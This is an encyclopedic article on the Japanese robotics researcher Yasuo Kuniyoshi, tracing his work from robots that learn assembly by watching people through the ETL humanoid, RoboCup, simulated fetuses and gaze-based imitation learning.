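# Yasuo Kuniyoshi: from the Electrotechnical Laboratory to the University of Tokyo

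## Doctoral work on robots that learn by watching people

Yasuo Kuniyoshi (國吉康夫) is a Japanese researcher in robotics and artificial intelligence who argues that human-like intelligence develops from having a body. He is a professor at the University of Tokyo, where he directs the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center. He also directs Goal 3 of the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme, which aims to have robots learning and acting by themselves alongside people by 2050. He is not the Japanese-American painter Yasuo Kuniyoshi (1889–1953), whose name is spelled the same in Roman letters.

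The biography that accompanies Kuniyoshi's *From Embodiment To Super-Embodiment* (2025), a keynote lecture, gives the main dates:

- 1991: doctorate from the University of Tokyo, then a post at the Electrotechnical Laboratory (ETL), a research institute of Japan's trade ministry
- 1996–97: visiting scholar at the AI Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- 2001: return to the University of Tokyo as associate professor, with a full professorship from 2005
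- 2012: director of the RIKEN CBS-Toyota Collaboration Center
- 2016: director of the AI Center

*Kuniyoshi Yasuo*, his entry in a database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, still lists him as a professor at the university in 2026.

Most of Kuniyoshi's career rests on embodiment, the idea that a body's shape, materials, senses and surroundings help the brain or program produce intelligent behaviour. The University of Tokyo's *In pursuit of artificial intelligence with a human mind*, an interview article, describes a robot with animal-like muscles that jumps by tensing its whole body, releasing the force and relaxing in the air. The robot's build produces the leap, and no computer corrects the movement on the way. In the 2025 lecture, Kuniyoshi said that a body constrains all of an agent's interactions with its surroundings in a consistent way, which gives structure to the information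 the agent receives without determining what that information is about. Agents with similar bodies share these constraints on how they interact with their surroundings.

He reached this position gradually. The University of Tokyo article traces it to experiments in the 2000s. His doctoral system drew much more on the symbolic AI of its day, in which a program reasons over explicit statements about objects and goals.

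### Programming a robot in the 1980s

The usual industrial robot was, and largely still is, a single arm, or manipulator. To program it, an operator drove the arm from one position to the next with a hand-held control box. The controller stored the positions, and the robot then played them back. Hirukawa (1987) complained in *ロボットマニピュレータの自律的動作計画に関する研究*, a Kobe University thesis on motion planning for robot arms, that almost no industrial robot could plan its own movements. People had to teach every movement, which took a very long time. Playback also fails easily because the controller stores the positions but not their purpose. If a part lies a few centimetres from its expected place, the gripper misses it.

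Some researchers hoped a computer could write the program from a description of the finished product. In *Task Recognition with Polyhedral Objects*, Ikeuchi and Suehiro (1994) judged a complete and practical system of that kind "exceedingly difficult" to build.

In imitation learning, a robot acquires a task from human demonstrations instead of having each movement programmed. One way to demonstrate is to guide the robot's arm by hand. *Visual Imitation Learning from One-Shot Demonstration* (2024) notes that the result transfers poorly from one type of robot to another and that guiding an arm through a long task is impractical. Kuniyoshi wanted the person to do the job with their own hands while the robot watched. This is easy for the teacher but much harder for the robot, because only a few of the thousands of changes in a video matter to the task.

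*Applying Learning-from-observation to household service robots* (2023) divides the field by what the robot copies. A "bottom-up" school has the robot mimic the teacher's trajectory, while a "top-down" school first extracts the essence of the behaviour and then fits it to the robot. The argument for extraction is that the teacher's exact path may be useless to a robot with a different build, height and weight, or in changed surroundings. The bottom-up school has nonetheless become the mainstream with the rise of machine learning. Kuniyoshi's early method was top-down.

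### The student and the thesis

Kuniyoshi settled on AI as an undergraduate and, as he told the University of Tokyo, read every book and paper on AI and cognitive science in the library. In graduate school he moved on to the psychology of vision and to philosophy, looking for anything that would help him build a robot that could recognise and imitate human actions. This wide reading suited the problem, because robot engineers had methods for moving an arm but knew far less about what counts as one action or how an observer can tell where it ends.

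Few people shared Kuniyoshi's interest, which disheartened him. People at conferences told him, "That's a great idea, but it'll never work." He kept going, and came to think that a problem everyone calls impossible is more worth working on because nobody else has taken it on. He was probably a little less alone than he remembered decades later, since Ikeuchi and Suehiro were soon developing a system with much the same aim, which they called assembly-plan-from-observation.

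Kuniyoshi received his Doctor of Engineering from the University of Tokyo on 29 March 1991. His thesis was *知能ロボットによる人間の行為の観察と理解に関する研究*, or "Research on the observation and understanding of human actions by an intelligent robot". An early section presents manual work as an example of human action, and the next chapter covers how actions are structured and how to represent them. He apparently used assembly as a test case for how a robot could understand human actions more generally.

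The National Diet Library's record of the thesis lists no supervisor. The most likely candidate is Hirochika Inoue, a professor in the university's Department of Mechano-Informatics. He co-wrote the main papers with Kuniyoshi and Masayuki Inaba, and in 1991 and 1992 he led a project on the same subject, funded by a grant of 6.8 million yen. Inoue's *Research of an intelligent robot which observes human action sequences, understands these* summarises the project.

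### From watching to doing

The early papers use the name "teaching by showing". Kuniyoshi had moved to ETL by the time of the long account, *Learning by watching* (Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue, 1994), and the method has kept the name in that title. A robot watches a person assemble something, derives a reusable plan, and carries it out in a different workspace. The group tested the method on block assembly. The simplest case, in which a person picks up block A and sets it on block B, is enough to follow the stages.

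Two video cameras film the table. The system finds the hand by subtracting each image from the one before and locating the region that keeps changing. It then tracks chosen feature points with both cameras at once and computes their depth from the difference between the two views, which yields a stream of three-dimensional positions. Inoue's 1991 annual report on the project adds a method for tracking objects that change shape, in which several trackers follow the same object and each limits where the others can go.

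The tracking relies on correlation. The computer takes a small patch of one image, compares it with nearby places in the next image and moves to the best match. This requires an enormous number of simple calculations, so the team added special correlation chips to do them. Even with the chips, the team reported only that following a person at ordinary speed had become possible "in principle". The chips were added after the thesis, so the earlier demonstrators may well have had to move carefully.

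**Cutting the movement into actions.** Reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and releasing run into one another, and the raw position data doesn't show where one ends and the next begins. In *人間が実演して見せる作業の実時間視覚認識とそのロボット教示への応用* (roughly, "Real-time visual recognition of tasks demonstrated by a human, and its application to teaching robots"), Kuniyoshi, Inoue and Inaba (1991) define an action as a partial change of state over an interval of time, so the system needs to describe only the few facts that the action alters. They defined a set of events that mark the boundaries between actions in hand assembly, and the program detects these events from changes in visual features over time. In the example, one boundary would be when block A starts to move with the hand, and another would be when it comes to rest on block B.

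Checking every pair of objects in each image would have overwhelmed a computer of the period. In *Indexicality and Dynamic Attention Control in Qualitative Recognition of Assembly Actions*, Kuniyoshi and Inoue avoid this by controlling where the system looks. They analyse an action into attention, context and change. When the system has to switch its attention, for example from the moving hand to the block it is approaching, they treat the context as having switched too and mark the end of an action.

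The program names the action using "indexical features", which are quick to compute and directly indicate a type of action. These features are reliable only while attention and context are right. A hand moving down towards the table could mean "place" if it holds a block and "reach" if it is empty. An "attention stack" keeps track of where to look, when, and at what level of detail. It grows at the important moments of the task and shrinks between them.

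**Turning actions into symbols.** The program represents the hand and the blocks as nodes in a network and the relations between them as links. When the person grasps block A, the program adds a grasp link between the hand and the block. When the block comes to rest on B, it adds a support link between A and B, and it removes the grasp link once the hand lets go. Inoue describes recognizing assembly operations as managing these links. The output for this example amounts to "pick up A, place A on B" and leaves out the arm's path, its speed and any hesitation.

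The program builds a plan by analysing which operations depend on which and arranging them in a hierarchy, because the order a person happens to use is partly accidental. If someone stands up two pillars and lays a beam across them, both pillars must be in place before the beam, but either pillar can go up first. Inoue describes this method as tying the basic actions to higher goals instead of memorising a fixed sequence.

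To carry out the plan, the robot starts with the blocks in different positions from the demonstration. A separate vision program recognises the starting arrangement, and the system fills in the plan with the objects and positions it has found, then turns the result into commands for the arm. The robot pursues an equivalent goal, putting A on B wherever B is, which playback could not do. According to the *1992 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1992), the group ran the whole process on a real manipulator with the objects in a different layout from the demonstration. *The meaning of action*, a later review of the field, gives a household example of the same need, in which a robot that has watched someone lay a dinner table may have to handle the plates, cutlery and glasses in another order when the setting changes.

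### How well it worked

Kuniyoshi and colleagues reported that in the 1991 experiment the system recognised each action correctly in real time and then carried out the task. Two years later, in *Qualitative Recognition of Ongoing Human Action Sequences*, Kuniyoshi and Inoue (1993) were more cautious about their own block experiments, which they said showed "the possibility" of producing symbolic descriptions in real time. Both are claims that the chain can work from end to end, and neither, including "each action correctly", should be read as an error rate over many tasks and demonstrators. Still, people had told Kuniyoshi that it could not be done at all, and a working chain was a fair answer to them.

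Blocks also suit the method unusually well. They are rigid, they sit flat, and one block either rests on another or does not. The full English title of the group's 1991 work, *Teaching by Showing*, limits its subject to "pick and place" actions. Tightening a screw or folding a cloth would need events that the researchers had not defined, and the program could not invent new ones. The scene also needed preparation, because the tracker had to have a moving object's starting position and size before it could follow it. Ikeuchi and Suehiro argued that because the system relied on vision alone, without knowledge from analysing geometric models of the objects, it could handle only a restricted range of operations.

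Factories were slow to adopt these methods. *Teaching of Grasp/Graspless Manipulation for Industrial Robots by Human Demonstration*, a 2002 set of slides by Maeda, Ishido and colleagues, cites Kuniyoshi's and Ikeuchi's work of 1994 and calls teaching by showing "not ready for industrial application". Its objections concern cost and effort rather than the principle: complicated software, troublesome calibration and expensive hardware such as special sensors.

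The problem of where to divide a demonstration also arises in Kuniyoshi's later work on imitation learning with neural networks. *Understanding via Gaze* (2025), from his own group, divides demonstrations at shifts in human gaze, whereas his early system marked the end of an action by a shift in the machine's attention. The paper notes that methods which look for changes in the relation between hand and object, the cue he used in 1991, need advanced image processing to identify and track both.

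Other researchers have returned to something close to the original design. *SparTa* (2026) builds a series of graphs from the movements of objects, treats changes in the graphs as events, and interprets the events as grasps and placements. The graphs resemble the hand-and-block links of 1991, though *SparTa* matches objects with pre-trained visual features and infers target positions from several demonstrations. It aims to address a problem with robots that learn only motions, which typically cannot detect whether they have achieved the intended result because, unlike Kuniyoshi's plan, they contain no representation of it.

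The plan could pass from a person to a mechanical arm because it didn't record how either one moves. That omission hardly matters for setting down a block, but it matters a great deal for getting up off the floor. Kuniyoshi's group later found that success in getting up depends on the body passing through a narrow range of states at one critical moment, which a plan like "Pick up A, place A on B" can't describe.

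## The Electrotechnical Laboratory years, 1991 to 2001

Kuniyoshi worked at the Electrotechnical Laboratory (ETL) in Tsukuba for ten years. Japan's trade ministry, then called the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), funded the laboratory. According to a staff biography at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), ETL became AIST in April 2001, the year Kuniyoshi left for the University of Tokyo. His papers list him in ETL's Autonomous Systems Section in 1994, in its Intelligent Systems Division by 1998, and in that division's Humanoid Interaction Laboratory in 2000.

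ETL seems to have offered Kuniyoshi money and time to build an expensive machine with no intended product or task. From 1996 he and his colleagues built a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human body plan, to study how such a body could interact with people and things. *Continuous Humanoid Interaction*, by Cheng, Nagakubo and Kuniyoshi, credits the money to ETL and to two programmes of Japan's Science and Technology Agency, one of them for brain science. Honda, by contrast, set out to make its humanoids walk. MITI's own Humanoid Robotics Project, which started separately two years after Kuniyoshi's, took Honda's robot and looked for jobs it could do. Universities had some of the same freedom as ETL, and Waseda University had a piano-playing humanoid in the 1980s, so ETL probably differed from them only in degree.

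The computer science bibliography dblp also lists papers from his time at ETL on robots for inspecting nuclear power plants and on "evolvable hardware", circuits that rewire themselves to improve a robot's navigation.

### Robots that cooperate by watching each other

At ETL, Kuniyoshi put cameras on mobile robots and had the robots watch each other instead of a person. *Vision-based behaviors for multi-robot cooperation* (Kuniyoshi, Riekki and colleagues, 1994) describes robots that worked together without a central controller or explicit messages. Each robot had to work out what another was doing by looking at it, and then respond.

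The group demonstrated three behaviours on real robots in a complex environment: chasing one particular robot among several and positioning itself against it, removing an obstacle from another robot's path, and passing an object to another robot. The robots observed these actions by analysing optical flow, the pattern of movement across a camera image, and by tracking objects in stereo.

The control system was behaviour-based: many simple routines linking sensing to action ran in parallel, with no central plan. Such routines can easily give a robot conflicting commands, so the group added two memory buffers, one for the space around the robot and one for the camera image, and placed movable markers in them. The markers controlled which information reached each routine. A marker on the obstacle, for example, would let the routines for approaching and pushing work on that object and ignore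 everything else. Kuniyoshi's doctoral program had used its attention stack for a similar purpose.

A robot that needs no messages could in principle help a person or a machine from another maker. However, three demonstrations show little about how often the robots misread each other.

### A robot head that learned to look

Watching a moving robot requires a wide view to find it and a detailed view to see what it is doing, but with an ordinary lens, a wider view means less detail. Kuniyoshi addressed this problem with ESCHeR, a pair of motorised cameras that he described with Nobuyuki Kita, Sebastien Rougeaux and Takashi Suehiro in 1995. ESCHeR uses active stereo vision, which means that it turns its cameras towards the object of interest. Its four joints turn each camera sideways independently, tilt both cameras together and pan the whole head.

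Its lenses imitate the human eye, which sees fine detail only in a small central area, the fovea. They cover 120 degrees and magnify the centre up to 7.7 times as much as the edge. The projection is ordinary within 2.5 degrees of the centre, spherical beyond 20 degrees, and logarithmic in between. The logarithm helps a program recognise objects. If an object's image doubles in size, a point at distance r from the centre moves to 2r, and log 2r = log 2 + log r. Every point therefore shifts by the same amount, and a shifted pattern is easier to match than a stretched one.

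In Berthouze and Kuniyoshi (1998), in *Emergence and Categorization of Coordinated Visual Behavior Through Embodied Interaction*, the head learned to control its own gaze. Each joint had a separate controller, with no explicit connection to the others. The controller added two commands together:

joint command = feedback command + network command

The feedback command is a crude reflex that pushes the joint in proportion to the target's distance from the centre of view. A small neural network produces the other command. The network is trained by feedback-error learning, a method Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues introduced in 1987, which uses the feedback command as the network's error signal. A large feedback command indicates that the network's command was wrong, and the network adjusts. As the network improves, the feedback command shrinks. This method does not require anyone to give the robot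 the correct motor command, which would be difficult to supply for a continuously moving robot.

The researchers moved a point of light by hand in front of the head while the right eye learned and the left eye used only its fixed reflex. After about 20 seconds the networks were dominant, and the right eye's remaining error never exceeded 2 degrees. Part of that error came from a 50-millisecond delay between taking an image and moving the motors. When bright objects appeared at random at least 20 degrees off centre, the right eye reached them on average five times faster than the left. It made a 20-degree jump in 100 milliseconds, while a person takes about 60.

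The pan joint made the problem harder, because the head could now look left by turning its eyes, its neck, or both in any proportion. When the researchers switched this joint on, the head vibrated rapidly for a while and then settled into a stable pattern in which eyes and neck moved together. The controllers coordinated without being directly connected, because each one detected the effects of the others through the camera image and learned to compensate.

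Berthouze and Kuniyoshi explained this by saying that "the body imposes consistent constraints on the interaction". Kuniyoshi made almost the same point in his 2025 lecture, so he had reached the central idea of embodiment before the experiments of the 2000s.

The researchers helped the robot learn by holding back the pan joint until the eyes were stable and by using a swinging pendulum as the target, because its regular motion made learning easier. Even so, a sudden break in what the robot saw could reset everything it had learned. To give it a longer memory, they added a self-organising map, a kind of network that groups similar patterns without labels, so that the robot could recognise a familiar combination of sight and movement and repeat it. They hoped this would lead to imitation, with the head following a waving hand, recognising its own motion as a familiar type, and responding with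 a movement of that type.

### The visit to MIT

During Kuniyoshi's stay at the MIT AI Lab in 1996–97, Rodney Brooks's group there was building Cog, a humanoid upper body intended to acquire human-like abilities through interaction instead of following a model of each task. Its vision system dealt with the same trade-off between wide view and detail as ESCHeR. *A Binocular, Foveated Active Vision System* (Scassellati, 1999) describes a platform with three degrees of freedom and four colour cameras. Each eye had one camera for the wide view and another for detail, whereas ESCHeR combined the two in a single lens.

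There is little evidence that Cog prompted Kuniyoshi's turn to humanoids. ESCHeR came before the visit, and the ETL humanoid project started in 1996, the year the visit began. Cheng and colleagues cite the Cog group among several who believed that human-like abilities require a complete body, and write that their ideas "coincide", which shows agreement but not necessarily influence. They also criticise Cog, arguing that each of its subsystems was designed as if it had complete control of the robot, so combining them might be difficult.

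### The ETL humanoid

Kuniyoshi and Akihiko Nagakubo argued for using a humanoid as a research tool in 1997, and Gordon Cheng later joined them. By 2000 they had finished the upper body, code-named Jack. It had 24 motorised joints: six in each arm, three in the torso, three in the head and neck, and three for each eye. Seven desktop computers controlled it through cables. The complete robot was to stand 160 centimetres tall and weigh 60 kilograms. Papers from 2001 onwards describe a full-body version.

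The group wanted a body as capable as an adult's and not tuned to any one job, so an arm could reach, push and support the robot's weight. When an arm had no movement to make, its controller cut the motor current to zero, so the arm went slack and a person could move it freely. The robot monitored this handling and took the furthest position the joint reached as its new limit.

Cheng and colleagues wanted all the senses to affect the robot's behaviour all the time. Other humanoids switched between modes, and a robot in one mode might discard information that mattered to another. In their system every sense sends in a proposed movement, and a simple formula blends the proposals:

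output = Σ αᵢaᵢvᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here vᵢ is the movement, with a direction and a speed, that cue i would produce on its own. The activation aᵢ measures how persistently the cue has been present, and so how far to trust it. The weight αᵢ lets the designers strengthen or weaken a cue. Suppose vision alone would turn the robot 10 units to the left and has an activation of 3, while hearing alone would turn it 10 units to the right and has an activation of 1. With both weights at 1, the robot turns (30 − 10) / 4 = 5 units to the left. If the person walks out of sight, the activation for vision drops and the robot comes to rely on hearing, without anyone programming a switch between the two.

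The inputs were simple too. The vision program looked for skin-coloured regions and picked out a head and two arms by features such as shape and depth. It took about 17 milliseconds per image, fast enough for live video. For hearing, the robot compared the sound spectra at its two microphones and turned towards the stronger side, which let it follow a baby's rattle.

In the main demonstration, the robot turned to a person and followed them. Once it could see the head and both arms, it copied the person's upper-body movements. It lost the person when they left its view, turned back when they made a sound, and started copying again. The recorded run lasted more than four minutes, and others lasted 20 to 30 minutes in an ordinary, unprepared room.

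The copying was shallow because the program only measured how the person's arms moved in the image and passed that motion to the robot's motors, without identifying the person's goal. This was almost the reverse of Kuniyoshi's doctoral system, which reproduced the goal of an action but not the movement. Learning and memory were planned but had not yet been added. Jack did, however, keep going when a person wandered off or pushed its arm.

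### RoboCup

In 1993 Kuniyoshi, Minoru Asada and Hiroaki Kitano decided to start a Japanese football contest for teams of robots, provisionally called the Robot J-League after the country's new professional football league. Researchers abroad wanted to take part, so it became the Robot World Cup, or RoboCup. The first official tournament took place in Nagoya in August 1997.

The founders chose football because it is hard in ways that chess is not. *RoboCup: A Challenge Problem for AI* (1997), by Kitano, Asada, Kuniyoshi and others, compares the two games. A chess position stays still while the player thinks, both players can see all of it, and one program can choose every move. In football the situation changes constantly, each robot sees only part of it through imperfect sensors, and the players must make separate decisions while working as a team. A shared game also lets research groups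 compare methods that they would otherwise demonstrate only in their own laboratories.

Kuniyoshi helped to shape RoboCup and its tests. The University of Tokyo laboratory's publication list names him as a co-author of the founding paper, of a Japanese article on robot contests as research, and of *The RoboCup Physical Agent Challenge: Phase I* (1998). The last set three tasks for real robots: moving the ball to a chosen area, catching it, and passing it between two players. Passing is similar to the object hand-over in his 1994 experiments, and in 2002 he spoke at the RoboCup symposium on "Cooperation by Observation". His papers of the 1990s don't describe a football team of his own, so he probably did more to design RoboCup than to compete in it.

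However, a team can use hand-written rules and a good kicking mechanism to do well in a contest without teaching anyone much about how intelligence develops.

### Cognitive developmental robotics

Asada and Kuniyoshi took up that question more directly with Hiroshi Ishiguro and Karl MacDorman in *Cognitive developmental robotics as a new paradigm for the design of humanoid robots*, published in 2001 in the same journal issue as the paper on Jack. They argued that engineers usually build a robot's control system from their own understanding of its body and task, so the robot cannot go beyond what its designers foresaw. Cognitive developmental robotics would have the robot build up its own understanding through interaction, much as an infant does. Researchers could use the result to study human development as well as to make better machines.

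Researchers using this method design a control system that can develop. They also arrange the robot's surroundings, including the people who act as caregivers, so that it meets harder situations as its abilities grow. The authors preferred humanoids because their many joints and senses expose a learning method to difficulties that a simpler robot would not present. ESCHeR, a small example of the method, began with reflexes, learned to control its eyes before its neck, and practised on a target that its human teachers had made easy to follow.

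*Cognitive Developmental Robotics: A Survey* (2009), which Kuniyoshi wrote with Asada, Ishiguro and five others, extended the programme from a sense of one's own body to social behaviour. It also gave the method more structure. Researchers start with a hypothesis from neuroscience or developmental psychology, build a working model of it, and test the model in simulations, robots and people. Simulation is useful for processes that are hard to build into hardware, such as bodily growth, and Kuniyoshi later used it to study the human fetus.

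The main objection is that a robot can behave like an infant through different mechanisms. ESCHeR learned to move its eyes and neck together in a way that resembles a human reflex, but this does not show that babies learn the reflex by feedback-error learning. Berthouze and Kuniyoshi did not claim that it did, and wrote that copying a biological system faithfully was not their main concern.

The survey's answer is that a model should predict something researchers can look for in infants' behaviour or brain recordings, and that they should then use the findings to revise the model. This is a good answer when the model predicts something that its rivals do not. Without such a prediction, a successful robot can still show that a supposed requirement is unnecessary. ESCHeR coordinated its joints with no direct links between their controllers, so a developing brain might not need such links either,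 though anatomical studies would be needed to find out whether it has them.

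## The University of Tokyo laboratory since 2001

Kuniyoshi, a full professor at the University of Tokyo since 2005, directs the Laboratory for Intelligent Systems and Informatics (the ISI Laboratory) with Kohei Nakajima, an associate professor. The laboratory describes its goal as intelligent systems that behave appropriately in an uncertain and complex real world. It looks for the principles of intelligence in bodies, emergent behaviour, development and social life. The University of Tokyo's *Faculty and Laboratories of Department of Mechano-Informatics*, a staff list from 2022, gives the group's research topics as simulated infants, artificial muscles, inflatable robots, care for elderly people and technology for people with developmental disorders.

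Yoshiyuki Ohmura worked on a humanoid that gets up from its back and, much later, on imitation learning from human gaze. Ryuma Niiyama built jumping and running robots with artificial muscles, then soft and inflatable ones, and was an assistant professor in the laboratory in 2022. Tatsuya Harada worked with Kuniyoshi on image recognition, including "AI Goggles", a wearable system that labels images and learns new labels while in use. By 2022 he had his own Machine Intelligence Laboratory at the university. Hoshinori Kanazawa studies early development in simulated fetuses and real infants.

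Nakajima works on reservoir computing, which can use the motion of a physical object as part of a calculation, a very literal form of embodiment. Researchers feed a signal into something with complicated dynamics, such as a soft arm, and train only a simple formula that calculates the answer from its movements. In 2020, according to dblp, he and Kuniyoshi were in a group that used the dynamics of an air-driven artificial muscle in place of a sensor.

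The laboratory has received both public and company money. *Gaze-based dual resolution deep imitation learning for high-precision dexterous robot manipulation* (Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2021) lists funding from a national Grant-in-Aid for Scientific Research (A) and a project commissioned by the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, a Japanese state agency. Toyota Central R&D Labs helped pay for later work on two-armed robots.

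### Getting up and jumping

In 2004 Kuniyoshi's group described a humanoid that gets up from the floor by swinging its legs to build momentum and rolling onto its feet. The team began by analysing how people get up, rather than using the conventional method of calculating a path for every joint and correcting the robot whenever it strayed. According to the University of Tokyo, they found that the movement varied a lot, but that every successful attempt had to pass through a very narrow "gateway" at one moment.

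The gateway comes when the soles of the feet touch the ground. A person with too little momentum at that point will presumably roll back, and one with too much may topple forwards. A robot that gets this moment right needs fairly little precise control before and after it, because momentum and the shape of the body produce most of the movement. The group called this skill a "knack". The paper's title refers to perceiving such actions as well as performing them, which suggests a link with Kuniyoshi's doctoral work, since an observer who knows which moment matters can pay less attention to the rest.

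The idea reappeared in his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In 2020 Izumi Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi proposed finding critical states by measuring how much the expected reward varies with the choice of action. If every action leads to about the same result, the state isn't critical.

Niiyama's frog-like, two-legged robot Mowgli (2007) had animal-like muscles and could leap from the floor onto a chair. Niiyama, Satoshi Nishikawa and Kuniyoshi later built an "athlete robot" that ran under open-loop control, following its commands without using sensor readings to correct them.

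Kuniyoshi and his colleagues concluded from the studies of the 2000s that human behaviour depends more on the body and its surroundings than on control by the central nervous system. The robots are not strong enough evidence for this conclusion, because engineers had chosen each one's build and timing for a single movement.

 A body made for jumping doesn't explain how an animal comes to find a new movement when its surroundings change.

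### Movement from chaos

Kuniyoshi and Shinsuke Suzuki tackled that problem in 2004 with robots that had no programmed movements at all. Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development*, reviews the experiments. Each motor had its own chaotic map, a short formula that turns one number into the next:

f(x) = 1 − αx²

For α from about 1.4 to 2, the sequence can continue without repeating, and tiny differences between starting values grow. With α = 2, a sequence that starts at 0.30 reaches about −0.80 after six steps, while one that starts at 0.31 reaches about −0.25.

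One robot had twelve spring-mounted legs around its body. Each map took the angle of its own leg and set the force on that leg. The maps had at most weak, symmetrical connections, which did not favour any gait. They influenced one another mainly through the body, because a push from one leg shifted the whole robot and changed the angles of the other legs.

Within a few seconds the random thrashing settled into regular walking. When the robot hit a wall, the pattern broke down into chaos, and about 2.5 seconds later a different pattern emerged and the robot moved off in a new direction. Nothing in the system rewarded it for escaping. Chaos kept producing new combinations of leg movements, and the body and floor allowed some of them to stabilise. However, the robot had no destination and no memory, so it could not improve at dealing with walls.

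### The simulated fetus

Kuniyoshi wanted a system that could keep what it discovered, and he thought the work should start with development before birth. He compares development to a differential equation, whose solution depends on its starting conditions. The womb is also simpler than the outside world and has fewer disturbances to model.

According to *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics*, the early fetus models had 198 muscles and produced ordered movements that changed from one type to another. In one version, touch signals fed back into the circuits that drove the muscles, and connections grew stronger when both ends were active together. Jerky limb movements became more common first, then contacts between hand and face. Human fetuses show the same changes in the same order.

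Both changes were larger when the model's touch sensors were concentrated on the face, hands and feet, as they are in people, than when they were spread evenly. With this concentrated arrangement, a hand touching the face produced strong signals from both, which reinforced the muscle activity that had caused the contact. Tripling the strength of the connections from touch to muscle did not change the order in which the changes occurred.

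Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues (2016), in *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus*, built a much more detailed model of a fetus at 32 weeks of gestation:

- **Body:** 21 rigid parts, 20 joints, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors, based on scans and other anatomical data
- **Womb:** an elastic membrane filled with fluid that supports the body and resists its movements
- **Spinal cord:** a separate oscillator for each muscle, with no direct links between muscles
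- **Cortex:** 2.6 million simulated neurons and 5.3 billion connections, with long-range wiring based on brain scans of 15 preterm infants

The oscillators replaced the chaotic maps. Random input started the simulated fetus moving, and feedback from its own muscles then sustained the movement. Several statistical properties of its movements matched those of real fetuses. The cortex received sensory signals from these movements but did not control the muscles, because the nerve pathway for such control is immature at this age.

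The cortex learned by a rule that depends on timing. The connection from neuron A to neuron B grows stronger if A's signal arrives just before B fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. The weakening is slightly larger than the strengthening, so links between unrelated neurons fade towards zero. Sensors that tend to respond together therefore come to excite the same parts of the cortex.

Yamada and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated seconds in the womb, then ran an identical model on a flat, rigid bed. They repeated each condition five times. The cortex trained in the womb developed more regions that responded to a single body part, whether the head, arms, trunk or legs. Among the neurons that responded to signals about limb position and movement, 21.1% in the womb model responded only to input from several body parts at once, compared with 32.0% in the bed model.

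The difference came from the sensations. In the womb, fluid presses on the whole of a moving arm, so the arm's touch sensors respond together. On the bed, a leg that pushes down also changes the force on the back, so signals from separate body parts become mixed. The researchers then put both cortices into newborn-sized bodies and moved an arm in front of the eyes. The cortex trained in the womb had more regions that responded specifically to sight and bodily sensation together.

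In a simulation, researchers can change the surroundings and keep everything else the same, which they could not do with a human fetus. The simulation shows that a simple learning rule can produce a better-organised map of the body in fluid than on a hard surface, without anyone programming the map. It can't show that real fetuses build their maps this way, because the model leaves out the brain below the cortex, the cortex's layers and almost all biological growth. The statistical tests only compare simulations, so five more runs would add no evidence about real babies.

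Another problem is that the wiring came from brain scans of infants who were born at about 29 weeks on average and scanned at about 39, after some ten weeks outside the womb. This makes the starting brain less like that of a fetus at 32 weeks, but it can't explain the difference between the two conditions, which started with the same wiring.

Yamada and colleagues suggest that leaving the womb early might disrupt learning about the body, and they point to clinical reports of sensory difficulties in preterm children. Those reports fit the model but support it only weakly, because preterm babies also differ from full-term babies in their health and medical care. Kuniyoshi calls the rigid bed "an extreme version of preterm birth", whereas hospitals often position or swaddle babies to imitate the containment of the womb. Clinical trials would have to establish whether doing so improves brain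 development.

### From simulation to infants

Kanazawa, Yamada, Kuniyoshi and four colleagues studied real babies in *Open-ended movements structure sensorimotor information in early human development*, which the laboratory's publication list dates to December 2022. They used motion capture to record and compare the spontaneous movements of newborns and infants of about three months. They then used a musculoskeletal model to estimate the muscle activity and bodily sensations during each movement.

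The researchers traced how information passed between muscles and sensations across the body. They found groupings that depended on the body's structure and sequences of activity that recurred in different babies. These sequences were more common at three months than in newborns, though nobody had given the babies a task.

This ties the argument more closely to human development than the fetus model could, though the muscle signals are still simulated estimates. The comparison also does not establish cause and effect. Babies' movements may organise their nervous systems, as Kuniyoshi's theory holds, but maturing nerves and muscles could also make the movements more organised.

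### Learning where to look

The computer program from Kuniyoshi's doctoral work used hand-written rules to direct its attention. Since 2020 his laboratory has used the demonstrator's gaze instead. The demonstrator operates the robot's arms by remote control while wearing a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and an eye tracker records where the demonstrator looks.

The demonstrations consist of robot movements seen through robot cameras, so the robot no longer has to translate a human movement into one of its own. However, this approach gives up the original aim of learning from people who work with their own hands. A neural network learns to predict where the demonstrator would look, and the robot uses this prediction when it works alone. Other networks choose the arm's movements from the part of the image around that point.

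The method prevents objects outside the selected area from causing errors in the network that controls the arm, and it lets the system examine a small area in detail without processing the whole image at full resolution. ESCHeR achieved a similar effect with a special lens, while the newer robots crop an ordinary camera image.

Kim and colleagues tested this by having a robot pick up a thread and put it through the eye of a needle. The system used a blurred view of the whole scene for fast movements and a sharp patch around the predicted gaze for slow ones. Together, the two views contained less than 3% of the pixels in the full image. They also trained a separate network to back away and try again after a miss, because the human operators failed on 36.4% of their attempts.

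The robot threaded the needle in 13 of 16 trials. With only the blurred view and no gaze, it succeeded in 2 of 16, although it picked up the thread equally often. The gaze system therefore helped with the final, precise part of the task.

Some of that advantage came from a sharper image. But a network given the whole scene at full resolution never picked up the thread, and it took 220 hours to train instead of about 8. It probably had too little data, with roughly three and a half hours of demonstrations, to learn which of so many pixels mattered.

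In 2022 Heecheol Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi trained a two-armed robot to peel bananas. FreshPlaza reports that a person first operated the robot to peel hundreds of bananas, producing 811 minutes of demonstrations, and that the team divided the job into nine stages. The robot succeeded 57% of the time and took about three minutes per banana, according to The Japan Times (2022). The task is difficult because bananas vary in shape and bruise easily, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the attempt.

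### When the object moves

A robot's learned skills often fail when an object lies a few centimetres outside the area used in training. Takizawa, Karino and colleagues address this problem with GazeBot, described in *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck* (2025). GazeBot uses stereo vision to build a three-dimensional picture of the scene and keeps only a 20-centimetre cube around the point of gaze. An object looks much the same inside this cube wherever it is on the table.

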